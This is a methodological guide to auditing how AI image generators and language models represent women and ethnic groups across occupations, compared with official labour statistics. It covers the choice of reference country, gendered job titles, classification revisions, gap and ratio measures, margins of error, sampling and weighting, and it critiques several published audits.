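Leppälampi, Hyrynsalmi and Vanhala (2025) used this detail in *The Digital Mirror*. They selected occupations with at least 300 workers from Statistics Finland's table for 2020, covering all ten major groups, and sorted them into five bands by female share, with 15 to 20 in each. In March and April 2024, they generated four pictures of each occupation with Ideogram 1.0 and four with DALL-E 3.

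This produced 680 pictures. They discarded 78, mostly because a hat, a helmet or the camera angle hid the worker's face. Among the remaining pictures, women appeared in 153 of the 291 from Ideogram (52.6%) and 39 of the 311 from DALL-E 3 (12.5%).

Leppälampi and colleagues report results by band, without the average official share of the occupations in each. That average must lie somewhere within the band, which puts limits on the representation gap:

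| Women's share of the job in Finland | Women in Ideogram's pictures | Possible gap, points | Women in DALL-E 3's pictures | Possible gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 90% | 98.3% | −1.7 to +8.3 | 46.8% | −53.2 to −43.2 |
| 60–90% | 64.8% | −25.2 to +4.8 | 8.9% | −81.1 to −51.1 |
| 40–60% | 48.4% | −11.6 to +8.4 | 3.2% | −56.8 to −36.8 |
| 10–40% | 34.8% | −5.2 to +24.8 | 0.0% | −40.0 to −10.0 |
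| Under 10% | 7.6% | −2.4 to +7.6 | 1.8% | −8.2 to +1.8 |

DALL-E 3 clearly showed too few women in the first four bands. The researchers say it overrepresented men in all five, which is likely, but the bands alone don't prove it for the fifth.

They also conclude that Ideogram reflected the real distribution of women and men, because its result fell inside every band. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, since Ideogram's average in jobs that are 60–90% women could be as much as 25 points too low. An average can also hide errors that cancel out. If Ideogram had drawn only women in half of the balanced occupations and only men in the other half, its average would have been about 50%, which is inside the band. With at most four pictures per occupation, the study also provides little evidence about any single job.

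The researchers also gave the two generators slightly different prompts. They gave Ideogram only the job title, such as "Speech therapist", but asked DALL-E 3, through ChatGPT, for "An image of a speech therapist." Ideogram produced its four pictures together, which the researchers suggest encouraged variety, while DALL-E 3 had to be prompted several times to produce four.

How the model is prompted can matter more than the choice of country. In the two most male bands, DALL-E 3 drew one woman in just over 100 pictures, but in Wan and Chang's single-person pictures of mostly male jobs, it drew women about 65% of the time. Wan and Chang used a different list of jobs and a small sample, but no plausible difference between Finland and the United States could explain the gap.

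Official statistics also don't cover everything about how a generator depicts women. Of the women in Ideogram's pictures, 19.0% had wrinkles or greying hair, compared with 44.9% of the men. For DALL-E 3, the figures were 2.6% and 22.1%. Finland's data on workers' ages could provide a rough check, although wrinkles in a picture are not the same as a recorded age. There is no official figure for smiling, which was much more common among the women (72.9% across both generators) than the men (29.5%).

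Countries that use the same occupational classification can still have different proportions of women in each occupation. Leppälampi and colleagues argue that their results apply globally because most countries use ISCO-08, but they acknowledge later in the paper that some occupations would fall into a different band in another country. Their prompts, which were in English and didn't mention Finland, didn't imply a Finnish reference figure any more than an American one.

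The result for DALL-E 3 probably holds in other countries too. Its figure of 3.2% women in the balanced occupations would be accurate only in a country where those jobs are as male-dominated as carpentry is in the United States. Ideogram's result of 48.4% is much less certain to hold elsewhere. If women were 60% of the workers in the same occupations in another country, Ideogram's figure would be almost 12 points too low.

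### Generated stories and Swiss figures

A 2025 master's thesis by Konstantina Timoleon at ETH Zurich compared language models with Swiss labour statistics. Gadhia and colleagues report that those models skewed towards female characters when the prompt left gender open, and they found a similar skew in OLMo 3 using American figures. The agreement suggests that the skew is not specific to one country's workforce, but comparing the same set of stories with both countries' statistics would be a stronger test.

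Part of the OLMo study doesn't require a reference country. Gadhia and colleagues compared the model before and after post-training, which turns a program that continues text into an assistant. After the last stage, the odds that a character was female (the number of women divided by the number of men) were 3.14 times those in the original model. If the original model had written equal numbers of women and men, about 76% of the final model's characters would be women.

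The study also shows that an audit can use the international job classification and still rely on one country's figures. Gadhia and colleagues used ISCO-08's 43 sub-major groups to remove titles such as "philanthropist" and "mobster", then matched the remaining jobs to American categories. "Entrepreneur" had no close American match, so they used "Managers, all other". They describe their baseline as centred on the United States and treat it as a reference point, not a target for the model.

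### Which country to compare with

Sometimes the task determines which country's figures to use. If a company uses a model to simulate a survey of Canadian workers, the invented respondents should match Canadian figures. Outputs for the prompt "a doctor in Nairobi" should be compared with Kenyan figures, even if the only available source is old or broad.

The language of a prompt doesn't reliably show which country the user is in. Someone who types "a doctor" may be in the United States, Nigeria, India or Australia, and someone who types *un médecin* may be in France, Canada or Senegal. A person in Finland may also write in English because the generator works better in English.

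The developer's home country is no better a guide, since people in other countries use the model too. Van der Linden and colleagues tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral alongside American ones, and compared all four with the American workforce. This fairly tests how well each model would represent American workers, but it cannot show whether the DeepSeek model has learned the gender mix of Chinese occupations.

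Their results for race are even harder to transfer. On average, the four models overrepresented Hispanic workers by about 17 percentage points and Asian workers by about 12, and underrepresented Black workers by about 9. Among housekeepers, they overrepresented Hispanic workers by about 48 points. "Hispanic" is an American statistical category, and France, for example, doesn't record race or ethnicity in its census, so researchers can't repeat the calculation just by substituting another country's table.

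When a general prompt names no country, the simplest approach is to calculate the gap for several countries where people are likely to use the model. Suppose a generator draws women in 48% of its pictures of doctors. That is about 8 points above the American share, but it would be 7 points below the share in a country where 55% of doctors were women. The researcher could report both results and say that the direction depends on the country. If the generator drew women in 8% of the pictures, it would show too few by either figure.

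Averaging the countries produces a single number, but the evaluator has to choose how to weight them. If the second country has 100,000 doctors, a tenth as many as the United States, weighting these two countries by their number of doctors would give an average of about 41% women. Weighting them equally would give 47.5%. A company that wants to know what its customers see would do better to weight each country by how many people there use the generator, but outside researchers rarely have that information.

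Researchers can also name the country in the prompt and compare each set of outputs with that country's figures. Kazemi and colleagues found that language models reflect country-specific gender patterns when someone asks about them. Naming the country tests whether a model can reproduce the local pattern, but not which pattern it follows when the prompt names no country.

### Job titles with grammatical gender

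In many languages, job titles are gendered. A French prompt for a nurse has to use *infirmier* (masculine) or *infirmière* (feminine), and a Spanish prompt for a cleaner has to use *limpiador* or *limpiadora*. The official category includes both women and men, so neither form exactly matches the reference figure.

The masculine form is ambiguous because speakers have traditionally used it for a mixed group or for a person whose gender they don't know. A generator that responds to *infirmier* with pictures of men may be following the grammar rather than a stereotype. An auditor who compared those pictures with women's share of all nurses would find a huge gap even if the generator interpreted the French correctly.

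Testing both forms separates the two effects, but combining the results requires knowing how often people use each form. Suppose women appear in 10% of the pictures for the masculine form and 98% of those for the feminine form, and women are 87% of the country's nurses. If people type the two forms equally often, 54% of the pictures will show women, which is 33 percentage points too low. If they type the feminine form 90% of the time, 89.2% will show women, which is 2.2 points too high. The generator behaves the same way in both cases, so the gap changes only because of what people type.

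Some languages have neutral alternatives. German has *Lehrkraft*, a grammatically feminine noun for a teacher of any gender, although it sounds more official than *Lehrer* or *Lehrerin*. An auditor can also describe the work without a title, but the description may fit a different occupation. No wording is completely neutral, so the auditor should report the results for each form separately.

Grammatical gender also causes problems in a model's answers. In *Colombian Waitresses y Jueces canadienses*, Forcada Rodríguez, Perez-de-Viñaspre and colleagues (2025) asked five models from the Llama family to recommend jobs for a friend who had just been laid off. They varied the friend's country of origin, pronouns and current country, and wrote the prompts in English, Spanish and German. In one example, a model suggested "waitress" for a Colombian in the United States whose pronoun was the gender-neutral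 "xe". In another, a model suggested *limpiadora* (female cleaner) for a South African woman in Spain.

The 300,000 prompts produced many different job titles, partly because Spanish and German answers often contained both the masculine and feminine forms of the same job. For Llama3-Instruct, 4.1% of the titles were unique in English, 17.6% in Spanish and 26.6% in German. A researcher who looked these up without first merging the two forms would treat one occupation as two.

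Forcada Rodríguez and colleagues had another language model sort the job titles into 22 categories from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Human checkers agreed with the model on 87.6% of a sample of 250. A researcher who does this should test the sorting on both gendered forms of each title, because a language model may put the masculine and feminine names of the same German occupation in different categories. That would change the female share of both categories before any comparison with official figures.

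Forcada Rodríguez and colleagues used American job categories but not American figures for the share of women in each job. They measured bias against an equal distribution of recommendations across groups, and the Spanish prompts showed the least. Using official figures would have required a difficult choice about whom to count. For a Colombian woman looking for work in Spain, the relevant workers might be women in Colombia, women in Spain, or Colombian women already working in Spain. Only the last group matches all the details in the prompt, and a researcher would need microdata to find its occupations.

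Using a language without grammatical gender solves the problem for prompts, but it can make women harder to count in stories. Finnish, for example, uses the single pronoun *hän* for both "he" and "she", so a researcher has to rely on names and other clues. Training a model on such a language doesn't necessarily remove its stereotypes either. One of the five Llama models, Latxa, had additional training on Basque, which has neither grammatical gender nor gendered pronouns, but it still gave women and men very uneven recommendations in English. Latxa began as an English-heavy model, so its results don't show what a model trained only on Basque would do.

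### The revisions due in 2028

Both the international and the American occupational classifications are under revision. A meeting of experts in Geneva adopted the international one, ISCO-08, in December 2007 through ILO's *Resolution Concerning Updating the International Standard Classification of Occupations* (2007), replacing the 1988 version. A United Nations committee noted in UN Statistics Division's *Summary of Discussions* (2024) that the new revision covers conceptual and structural questions and that labour statisticians will consider it at their international conference in 2028. The agenda of UN Statistics Division's *UNCEISC meeting 2025* (2025) still listed it as work in progress, so ISCO-08 remains the current version in late 2026.

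In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget, part of the president's executive office, makes the final decision on the Standard Occupational Classification (SOC). A committee of federal agencies advises it, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Revising the Standard Occupational Classification*. A review of the SOC began with the Office of Management and Budget's *Statistical Policy Directive No. 10 Standard Occupational Classification (SOC)* (2024), a request for public comments that closed in August 2024. The office asked, among other things, whether to add occupations or groups for care workers and change the category for people who answer emergency calls.

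The committee was still studying the comments in September 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Standard Occupational Classification (SOC) System Update* (2025). The timetable in the bureau's *2028 SOC Revision* gave no date for the committee's recommendations, but it scheduled the final structure for 2027 and its first use by federal agencies for 2028.

New figures for AI audits may take longer. The Current Population Survey adopted the 2018 classification only in January 2020. With a similar delay, its first yearly averages under the new scheme would cover 2030. Countries that base their own schemes on ISCO-08 will also need time to revise them, and countries will probably switch in different years. During that period, one country's table could use the old groups while another's uses the new ones.

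The effect on an old benchmark will depend on which categories change. If the revision merged childcare workers (93.2% women) with nursing assistants (86.9%), the reference figure for either job would move by no more than 6.3 points. If it merged janitors with maids, the reference figure for janitors would rise by almost 19 points. A model that had overrepresented women among janitors could then appear to underrepresent them, even though neither the model nor the workforce had changed.

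A benchmark can remain usable after such a change if its publishers keep the count of women and men for every prompt, the mapping, and the edition of the classification it uses. Anyone can then recalculate the gap with the new categories. Statistics offices often code one set of survey answers under both the old and new schemes, which shows how many workers were reclassified and how many of those were women. Until such data exist, researchers should use the old reference figures to compare new models with old ones.

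## Calculate the gap between model output and official figures

The gap for one occupation is the difference between the model's figure and the official one. An audit covers dozens or hundreds of occupations, and its conclusion can depend on how it summarizes the results. For example, a generator's figures can correlate strongly with the official ones and still be off by an average of 25 percentage points.

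In the formulas below, *m* is the female share in the model's output and *r* is the reference figure.

### One occupation: the difference and the ratio

The representation gap is *m* − *r*, the percentage of women in the model's output minus the percentage in the official figures. For the generator that draws 8 women in 100 pictures of surgeons, against an official figure of 25.9%, the gap is −17.9 percentage points. Because every gap is in the same unit, a researcher can average gaps across jobs, but equal gaps can mean very different things. Carpenters are 3.1% women in the official figures, so a gap of −3.1 points means the pictures show no women. For nurses, the same gap means 84.2% women instead of 87.3%, a difference viewers are unlikely to notice.

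The alternative is to divide:

ratio = *m* ÷ *r*

The ratio for the surgeons is 0.31, so women's share of the pictures is about a third of their official share. If 1% of the pictured carpenters are women, the ratio is almost the same (0.32), although the gap is only −2.1 points. Ratios are unstable when *r* is small, and a researcher can't calculate one for brickmasons because women's published share is 0.0%. Ratios also depend on which group the researcher reports. The ratio for men in the surgeon pictures is 92 ÷ 74.1 = 1.24, which seems much milder than 0.31.

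Ratios are most useful for small groups. Shieh, Vassel and colleagues used one in *Language Models Generate Widespread Intersectional Biases* to analyse 500,000 short stories by five language models about students, workers and couples. The median ratio for non-binary characters was 0.10. For a group that makes up 1% of the population, that ratio corresponds to a gap of −0.9 percentage points, which would be easy to overlook in a table of gaps. The median for female characters was 1.07, or roughly 3.5 percentage points above their share of the population.

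In the stories about work, the median ratio was 1.34 for White characters and 0.22 for Middle Eastern or North African characters. However, Shieh and colleagues mostly divided by each group's share of the US population, not its share of the jobs in the prompts. If a group makes up a smaller share of doctors than of the population, a model whose stories about doctors matched the profession exactly would still get a ratio below 1 for that group.

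### Many occupations: five invented jobs and three invented models

Suppose that an audit covers five occupations, and that three models produce these female shares:

| Occupation | Official share | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 4% | 18% | 0% |
| B | 30% | 16% | 22% | 8% |
| C | 50% | 24% | 58% | 50% |
| D | 70% | 37% | 62% | 92% |
| E | 90% | 44% | 98% | 100% |

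The usual summaries rank the models differently:

| Measure | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the official shares | 0.996 | 0.964 | 0.973 |
| Average gap | −25.0 points | +1.6 points | 0.0 points |
| Average size of the gap, ignoring its sign | 25.0 points | 8.0 points | 12.8 points |
| Amplified occupations, out of A, B, D and E | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Slope of a straight line through the five points | 0.51 | 1.00 | 1.42 |

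The correlation is

Σ(*m* − *m̄*)(*r* − *r̄*) ÷ √[ Σ(*m* − *m̄*)² × Σ(*r* − *r̄*)² ]

where the bars mark averages over the occupations. It equals 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, whichever line that is. Model X shows about half the official share of women in every job and never shows a female majority, yet it has the best correlation of the three because it is so consistently wrong.

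The average gap is misleading for model Z, which exaggerates every imbalance. The model shows too few women in mostly male jobs and too many in mostly female ones, so the gaps cancel and the average is zero. Averaging the absolute gaps avoids this, but the result no longer shows whether the model overrepresents or underrepresents women. In practice, no model can score zero on this measure, because each result varies by chance. For a job that is half women, a model that generates women at exactly that rate would still miss the official share by about 4 percentage points on average in samples of 100 outputs.

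The choice of occupations also changes the correlation. Every gap for model Y is 8 points, but using only occupations B, C and D would lower its correlation from 0.96 to 0.91. A list of jobs dominated by men or by women, such as carpenters and receptionists, produces a high correlation almost automatically.

*Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (2023), an early audit of image generators, shows the same conflict in real data. Naik and Nushi collected 50 pictures per occupation from DALL-E 2 and from the first version of Stable Diffusion, and had three crowd workers label each picture. The share of women in each occupation's pictures correlated with 2022 US labour figures at 0.84 for DALL-E 2 and 0.87 for Stable Diffusion. But DALL-E 2 came within 5 percentage points of the official share in only 8 of 43 occupations, and Stable Diffusion in only 7. DALL-E 2 showed almost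 no women as chief executives or programmers, and Stable Diffusion showed almost all nurses and housekeepers as women.

With 50 pictures of a balanced job, even a generator that matched the workforce perfectly would land within 5 points only about half the time, so 43 out of 43 isn't a realistic target. Chance can't explain a count as low as 8, but it does make the generator look somewhat worse than it is.

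Some researchers instead compare rankings with Spearman's correlation, which uses only each occupation's position in a list. *MineTheGap* (2025) did this to validate a bias score. Its official ranking orders occupations from most to least lopsided, regardless of which gender is in the majority, so hairdressers (92.4% women) fall between groundskeepers (93.8% men) and carpet installers (92.3% men). Hairdressers would have the same place in the ranking if a generator drew 92.4% of them as men.

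### Counting amplified and reduced imbalances

Another summary is the number of occupations that show amplification. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) counted these for five image generators in *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*. They took all 575 entries in the US occupation table for 2023 and had a language model shorten each one to a job title. Each generator then produced 200 pictures per occupation, 40 for each of five wordings such as "a person working as" and "a colleague working as".

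They removed pictures that showed no person, nobody with a recognizable gender, or both women and men. They then dropped an occupation for a generator if fewer than 100 pictures remained. The official table gave a female share for 365 of the 575 entries. For each of these, they subtracted the model's share from the official one, so a positive number means the model showed too few women, which is the opposite of the sign convention used here.

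If the majority gender had a smaller share in the pictures than in the workforce, they counted the imbalance as reduced. Converted from percentages into numbers of occupations, the results are:

| Generator | Mostly male jobs: amplified | Mostly male jobs: reduced | Mostly female jobs: amplified | Mostly female jobs: reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux | 161 | 26 | 108 | 70 |
| Flux-Schnell | 165 | 22 | 113 | 65 |
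| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 159 | 28 | 94 | 84 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 148 | 39 | 75 | 103 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 153 | 34 | 73 | 105 |

Each of the five models amplified men's majority in at least 79% of the mostly male jobs. Girrbach and colleagues write that the Stable Diffusion models reduced women's majorities more often than they amplified them, but their figures show this only for the two Medium models.

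A generator that matched the workforce exactly would, by chance, fall slightly on the amplified side in about half of the jobs, so about half is the right baseline for these counts. By that standard, the result for mostly male jobs is striking, while the 94 against 84 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large shows almost no tendency.

The method also treats a change of half a percentage point the same as one of 40 points, and it counts a reversal as a reduction. If a generator drew only 10% of nurses as women, the method would classify the female majority as reduced. A researcher can avoid both problems by setting a tolerance, such as 5 points, and sorting the jobs into amplified, matched, reduced and reversed.

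Combining jobs before counting can blur the result further. Contreras (2025), in *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, requested one picture from each of 13 generators for each of 75 jobs, and compared groups of jobs:

| Group of 25 jobs | Men in US labour data | Men in the pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotypically male | 81.1% | 93.0% |
| Not stereotyped | 49.8% | 68.3% |
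| Stereotypically female | 17.0% | 22.5% |

Contreras concludes that the generators amplify occupational stereotypes, which is true of the first group. In the third group, however, the female majority is smaller on average in the pictures than in the workforce. Overrepresentation of men therefore describes the results for all three groups better than amplified stereotypes does. The labour figures are also indirect, because Contreras used the median of values retrieved by four language models instead of taking them straight from the official tables.

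### Van der Linden and colleagues: entropy, shift and slope

Van der Linden and colleagues combined several measures in one audit. They asked GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 and Mistral-medium each for 10,000 profiles of an American worker in each of 41 occupations, and DeepSeek V3.1 for 1,000 per occupation. Each request started a new conversation so that a model could not balance its answers against earlier ones. That makes about 1.27 million profiles, although the paper reports more than 1.5 million. The reference figures are US averages for 2023.

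They first measured how much the profiles varied within each occupation, using entropy. For two genders and a female share *p*, the formula is:

entropy = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

Entropy is 1 when women and men are equally common and 0 when everyone has the same gender. The official shares had an average entropy of 0.66, about the same as a job with an 83–17 gender split. The average was 0.45 for Gemini, 0.30 for GPT-4 and 0.15 for Mistral, which corresponds to a 98–2 split. In the typical occupation, DeepSeek and Mistral gave all their profiles the same gender. A company that asked one of these models for 1,000 invented electricians or nurses would get profiles that were almost all the same gender.

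Entropy doesn't show which gender is the majority, since a job with 23% women has the same entropy as one with 77% women. Women are 23% of chefs in the official data, but all four models made most chefs women (59% to 100%). Such reversals occurred in 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, and 20 of the 27 turned a mostly male job into a mostly female one. Gemini had ten, including software developers (20% women in the official data, 85% in its profiles) and engineers (15% and 78%).

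To describe the pattern across occupations, van der Linden and colleagues fitted a logistic regression:

ln[*m* ÷ (1 − *m*)] = *α* + *β*(*r* − *r*₀)

*m* and *r* are fractions, and *r*₀ is the median official share, about 36% for women. The left side can take any value, which keeps the fitted share between 0 and 100%. The intercept *α* gives the model's fitted share in an occupation that is 36% women. The paper calls the difference between that share and 36% the systematic shift. The slope *β* shows how quickly the model's share rises as the official share rises. Centring on the median puts the intercept where there are real occupations, since few jobs have close to 0% women.

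For all four models together, *α* was −0.85 and *β* was 13.26. Putting these values into the formula gives:

| Official female share | Fitted share in the profiles | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3% | −8.7 points |
| 20% | 4.9% | −15.1 points |
| 36% | 29.9% | −6.1 points |
| 50% | 73.2% | +23.2 points |
| 80% | 99.3% | +19.3 points |

The result for gender is S-shaped. The fitted share stays near zero in mostly male jobs, climbs steeply in the middle and flattens out near 100%. Every logistic curve has an S shape, so the informative part is how steep this one is. At the median occupation, each additional point in the official share adds 2.8 points to the fitted share. The paper still describes the exaggeration as small, with a slope only 0.17 above parity. That value is consistent with an average slope over almost the whole range of official shares, which can't be much higher because no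 output can rise by more than 100 points.

The shift is harder to interpret. The value of −6.1 points suggests that the models underrepresent women, but the curve is so steep that the sign depends on which official share is chosen as the centre. At an official share of 42%, the gap would be +6.6. When the models were fitted separately, three had positive shifts (GPT-4 +10.7, DeepSeek +9.1 and Mistral +6.9), and Gemini had −7.6. Those figures come from a robust regression, which gives less weight to occupations that strongly influence the curve. The ordinary regression in the paper's appendix implies +1.4 for Gemini.

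The paper marks all these shifts as significant at the 0.1% level, which overstates the evidence. For GPT-4, the standard error of *α* is 0.226 in the ordinary regression and 0.006 in the robust one. The robust figure is so small that it suggests the calculation treated 410,000 profiles as separate evidence about a pattern across only 41 occupations. The test also checks whether *α* differs from zero, which corresponds to a fitted share of 50% rather than the official 36%. With the ordinary standard error, GPT-4's shift could be from about 0 to 22 points.

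For race, the average gap and the fitted shift sometimes disagree:

| Group | Average gap across occupations | Fitted shift at the median occupation |
|---|---|---|
| White | −31 points | −32.1 points |
| Black | −9 points | −10.8 points |
| Hispanic | +17 points | +9.4 points |
| Asian | +12 points | +3.4 points |

Black workers have the smallest shortfall in percentage points but the largest in proportion. They make up about 11% of the median occupation, so a shift of −10.8 points removes nearly all of them from the model's output. The shortfall for White workers is partly due to overlap between the official categories.

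The average and median gaps for Asian workers differ because a few occupations with very large gaps raise the average. Mistral's share of Asian biologists was 87 percentage points above the official figure, and DeepSeek's share of Asian librarians was 82 points above it. At the median occupation, Mistral, DeepSeek and GPT-4 showed slightly too few Asian workers, while Gemini showed too many (+12.6 points). An audit that reported only the average gap of +12 points would give the wrong direction for the typical occupation in three of the four models.

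Gemini's results also show that entropy is a poor measure of accuracy. Its racial entropy averaged 1.26, almost equal to the official 1.32, while the other three models averaged between 0.62 and 0.83. Yet Gemini had the largest shift for White workers of the four models, at −44.3 points. Its profiles were about as varied as the workforce but had a very different racial mix.

### The margin of error of a gap

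A gap inherits error from both of the numbers in it. For *n* independent outputs, the 95% margin of the model's share is about

1.96 × √[ *m*(1 − *m*) ÷ *n* ]

With 100 outputs, the margin is largest at a share of 50%, where it is 9.8 points either way. At 8% it is 5.3 points. Like the formula for official shares, this one is unreliable near 0 and 100%. The Wilson interval, which Shieh and colleagues used, is more reliable there. If a generator draws no women in 100 pictures of carpenters, the Wilson interval runs from 0 to 3.7%, which just includes the official 3.1%.

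The survey and the model err independently, so their margins combine as squares:

margin of the gap = √[ (margin of the model's share)² + (margin of the official share)² ]

Both margins must have the same confidence level, so the researcher first has to convert the Bureau of Labor Statistics' usual 90% margins to 95%.

The official margin for surgeons is about 14.3 points after adjustment for today's smaller sample. The margin for the pictures, 8 of 100 showing women, is 5.3 points. The combined margin is √(5.3² + 14.3²) = 15.3 points, only about 1 point more than the official margin alone, so the gap of −17.9 points could lie between −33.2 and −2.6.

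For nurses, by contrast, the official margin is only 1.6 points. If a generator draws 80 women in 100 pictures, the gap is −7.3 points with a margin of 8.0 points, nearly all of which comes from the sample of pictures. The true gap could therefore be zero. If the share stayed at 80% over 1,000 pictures, the margin would shrink to 2.9 points, and it would be clear that the generator underrepresents women.

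### How many outputs to generate

More outputs reduce only the model's part of the error. The Bureau of Labor Statistics formulas give a simple rule for finding the point at which the survey's part becomes the larger one. With the 2006 parameters, adjusted for today's sample, the variance of an official share *p* is roughly

2,000 × *p*(100 − *p*) ÷ number of workers in the occupation

If the model's share is close to the official one, its variance is *p*(100 − *p*) ÷ *n*. This equals the variance of the official share when *n* is the number of workers divided by 2,000, so a yearly official share is about as precise as one from a random sample of one worker in 2,000.

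| Occupation | Outputs at which the two errors are equal | Margin of the gap, 100 outputs | Margin, 1,000 outputs | Margin, unlimited outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 28 | 20.9 points | 18.7 points | 18.4 points |
| Surgeons | 36 | 16.7 points | 14.5 points | 14.3 points |
| Bakers | 140 | 12.5 points | 8.6 points | 8.1 points |
| Carpenters | 580 | 3.7 points | 1.8 points | 1.4 points |
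| Registered nurses | 1,750 | 6.7 points | 2.6 points | 1.6 points |

With four times as many outputs as the second column lists, the combined margin is only 12% wider than it would be with unlimited outputs. A sensible limit is therefore about 150 pictures of surgeons, but 7,000 of nurses. An auditor with a fixed budget who generates 100 pictures of each occupation will have too many of judges and too few of nurses.

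These limits don't apply to a comparison between two models, because the official figure cancels out.

### Repeated prompts, seeds and temperature

The formula for the model's margin assumes that every output is an independent draw. In Gupta and Brown's audit of Stable Diffusion, the 100 pictures per occupation came from five wordings, each run with the same 20 random seeds. A seed sets the random noise from which a generator starts a picture. If some seeds tend to produce a woman whatever the wording, the 100 pictures provide less evidence than 100 independent ones. In the extreme case, if each seed produced the same gender in all five wordings, the audit would have only 20 independent results per occupation, and the margin would be 21.9 points instead of 9.8.

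Wording causes a similar problem if the researcher wants to generalize beyond the five sentences used. What counts then is how much the wordings disagree:

margin = 2.78 × (standard deviation across the five wordings) ÷ √5

The multiplier is 2.78 instead of 1.96 because five wordings are a very small sample. The standard deviation averaged 13.3 points for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, which gives a margin of 16.5 points. A researcher can reduce this margin by writing more wordings, rather than generating more pictures from the same five. Van der Linden and colleagues used only one wording, so their 10,000 profiles per occupation give a very precise estimate for that prompt but can't show how much the result would change with another.

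For language models, the temperature setting matters as much as the wording. It controls how far a model departs from its most likely next word. Suppose that a model gives "female" a probability *p* and "male" the rest at temperature 1. At temperature *T*, the probability of "female" becomes:

*p*^(1/*T*) ÷ [ *p*^(1/*T*) + (1 − *p*)^(1/*T*) ]

If *p* is 60%, the output is 55% female at a temperature of 2 and 69% at 0.5, and it approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero. Near zero, 1,000 repetitions give the same answer 1,000 times, and the margin formula would wrongly put the error at less than a percentage point.

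An audit should fix the temperature, report it, and ideally repeat part of the test at another value. Van der Linden and colleagues reasonably used the default settings to imitate ordinary use, but their entropy results apply only to those settings. They suggest varying the temperature in future work, and note that providers have retired some of the model versions they tested.

### Testing many occupations at once

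If a researcher tests each gap at the 5% level, a model that matched the workforce perfectly would still show a significant gap in about 1 in 20 occupations, or about 18 of 365. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits these false positives. The researcher sorts the *k* p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no larger than its position in the list times 0.05 ÷ *k*. That result and all those before it count as significant. On average, no more than about 5% of the reported findings should then be false.

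With three occupations and p-values of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.20, the limits are 0.017, 0.033 and 0.05, so the first two pass. The correction covers only the tests the researcher includes. Gupta and Brown applied it to ten tests of whether men were a majority and whether the models differed from one another. None compared an occupation with its official share. Gupta and Brown judged those gaps by whether they were several times larger than 9.8 points, without adding survey error. A gap of −62 points for social workers meets that standard, but a gap of 12 points for surgeons would not.

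When several models miss the same reference figure, their gaps are also not independent evidence. If the survey overstated women's share of surgeons by 8 points, the comparison would shift by 8 points toward underrepresentation of women for every generator in the audit.

With very large samples, even trivial differences become statistically significant. Van der Linden and colleagues, for example, report a shift of −0.5 points for Hispanic workers in DeepSeek's profiles with a p-value below 0.001. It is better to decide beforehand how large a gap would matter, for example 5 points, and test whether the observed gap exceeds it.

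### Weighting occupations by employment

An average over occupations needs weights, and most audits give every occupation the same one. Weighting by employment can reverse the result. Suppose that a generator draws 8% of surgeons and 97% of nurses as women, for gaps of −17.9 and +9.7 points. The simple average is −4.1 points. But nurses far outnumber surgeons, so the weighted average is

(73 × −17.9 + 3,528 × 9.7) ÷ (73 + 3,528) = +9.1 points

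The simple average describes a typical job title on the list. The employment-weighted average describes a set of pictures with the same mix of jobs as the workforce, which suits a company generating invented survey respondents. Neither describes what users see, because people don't request jobs in proportion to employment. Measuring what users see would require weighting each job by how often it appears in their prompts.

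Weighting by employment also makes the average more precise, because the survey measures large occupations best. For the five occupations in the sample-size table, the margin of error from the survey alone is about 5.0 points for the simple average and 1.2 for the weighted one. But nurses make up 69% of the weighted average, so it reflects little of the gaps in the other four occupations. If an audit publishes the gap and the number of workers for each occupation, readers can apply the weights that suit their purpose.

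## Decide whether a gap shows a fault in the model

Audits that use the same American labour figures find that AI models err in different directions. Image generators mostly show too many men. In Gupta and Brown's audit, four versions of Stable Diffusion underrepresented women by an average of 20 to 31 percentage points compared with the official figures. All five generators that Girrbach and colleagues tested exaggerated men's majority in most male-dominated jobs. Language models often show too many women. Gadhia and colleagues found this in OLMo 3's stories about workers, and van der Linden and colleagues found it at the median occupation for three of the four models they tested.

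Errors in the official figures can't explain why Stable Diffusion and OLMo 3 differ in how they represent scientists. Gupta and Brown used an official share of about half women, as did Gadhia and colleagues. Stable Diffusion's share of women was far below that, and OLMo 3's was above it. Correcting the official share would shift both gaps by the same amount, so the difference between the models must come from the prompts, the training process or the training data.

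### The same model, asked two ways

Prompts are the easiest explanation to test, because a researcher can keep the model fixed and change only the task. Kazemi and colleagues, most of them at the World Bank, did this in September 2026 with eight language models and 22 roles. Twelve roles were occupations, such as doctor and cook, and ten were household activities, such as caring for elderly parents. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.1, four general-purpose open models, and three models adapted for users in India, Kenya or Nigeria.

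In the direct version, the model had to say who typically does the work in a named country. The researchers scored the answers from −2 (almost always men) to +2 (almost always women). In the other version, the prompt didn't mention gender and asked for a piece of media, such as a script for a short video about an American person working as a doctor. The researchers then had another language model identify the main character's gender. They scored a man as −2, a woman as +2, and a character of no clear gender as 0. For comparison, they asked 695 adults the direct question: 205 in India, 260 in Kenya, 200 in Nigeria and 30 in the United States.

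The five general-purpose models' direct answers agreed well with the survey, with an average correlation of 0.81 across the four countries, but their scripts and stories had more men. Across all eight models, the average score fell by 0.72 (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 1.10) when the task changed from answering to writing. After conversion to percentages, men averaged 44% across the roles in the general-purpose models' direct answers and 66% in their generated media. For cooks, the figure rose from 16% to 79%, although the researchers disclose that the Yoruba translation confused cooks with police officers.

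Some of this shift may come from the scoring. A direct answer could receive five scores and a character only three. When the researchers reduced the direct answers to three scores, about 75% of the shift remained, but the remaining shift was only marginally significant on their strictest test. They also used a low temperature of 0.3, which could turn a small majority of male cooks into a large one but couldn't create a majority.

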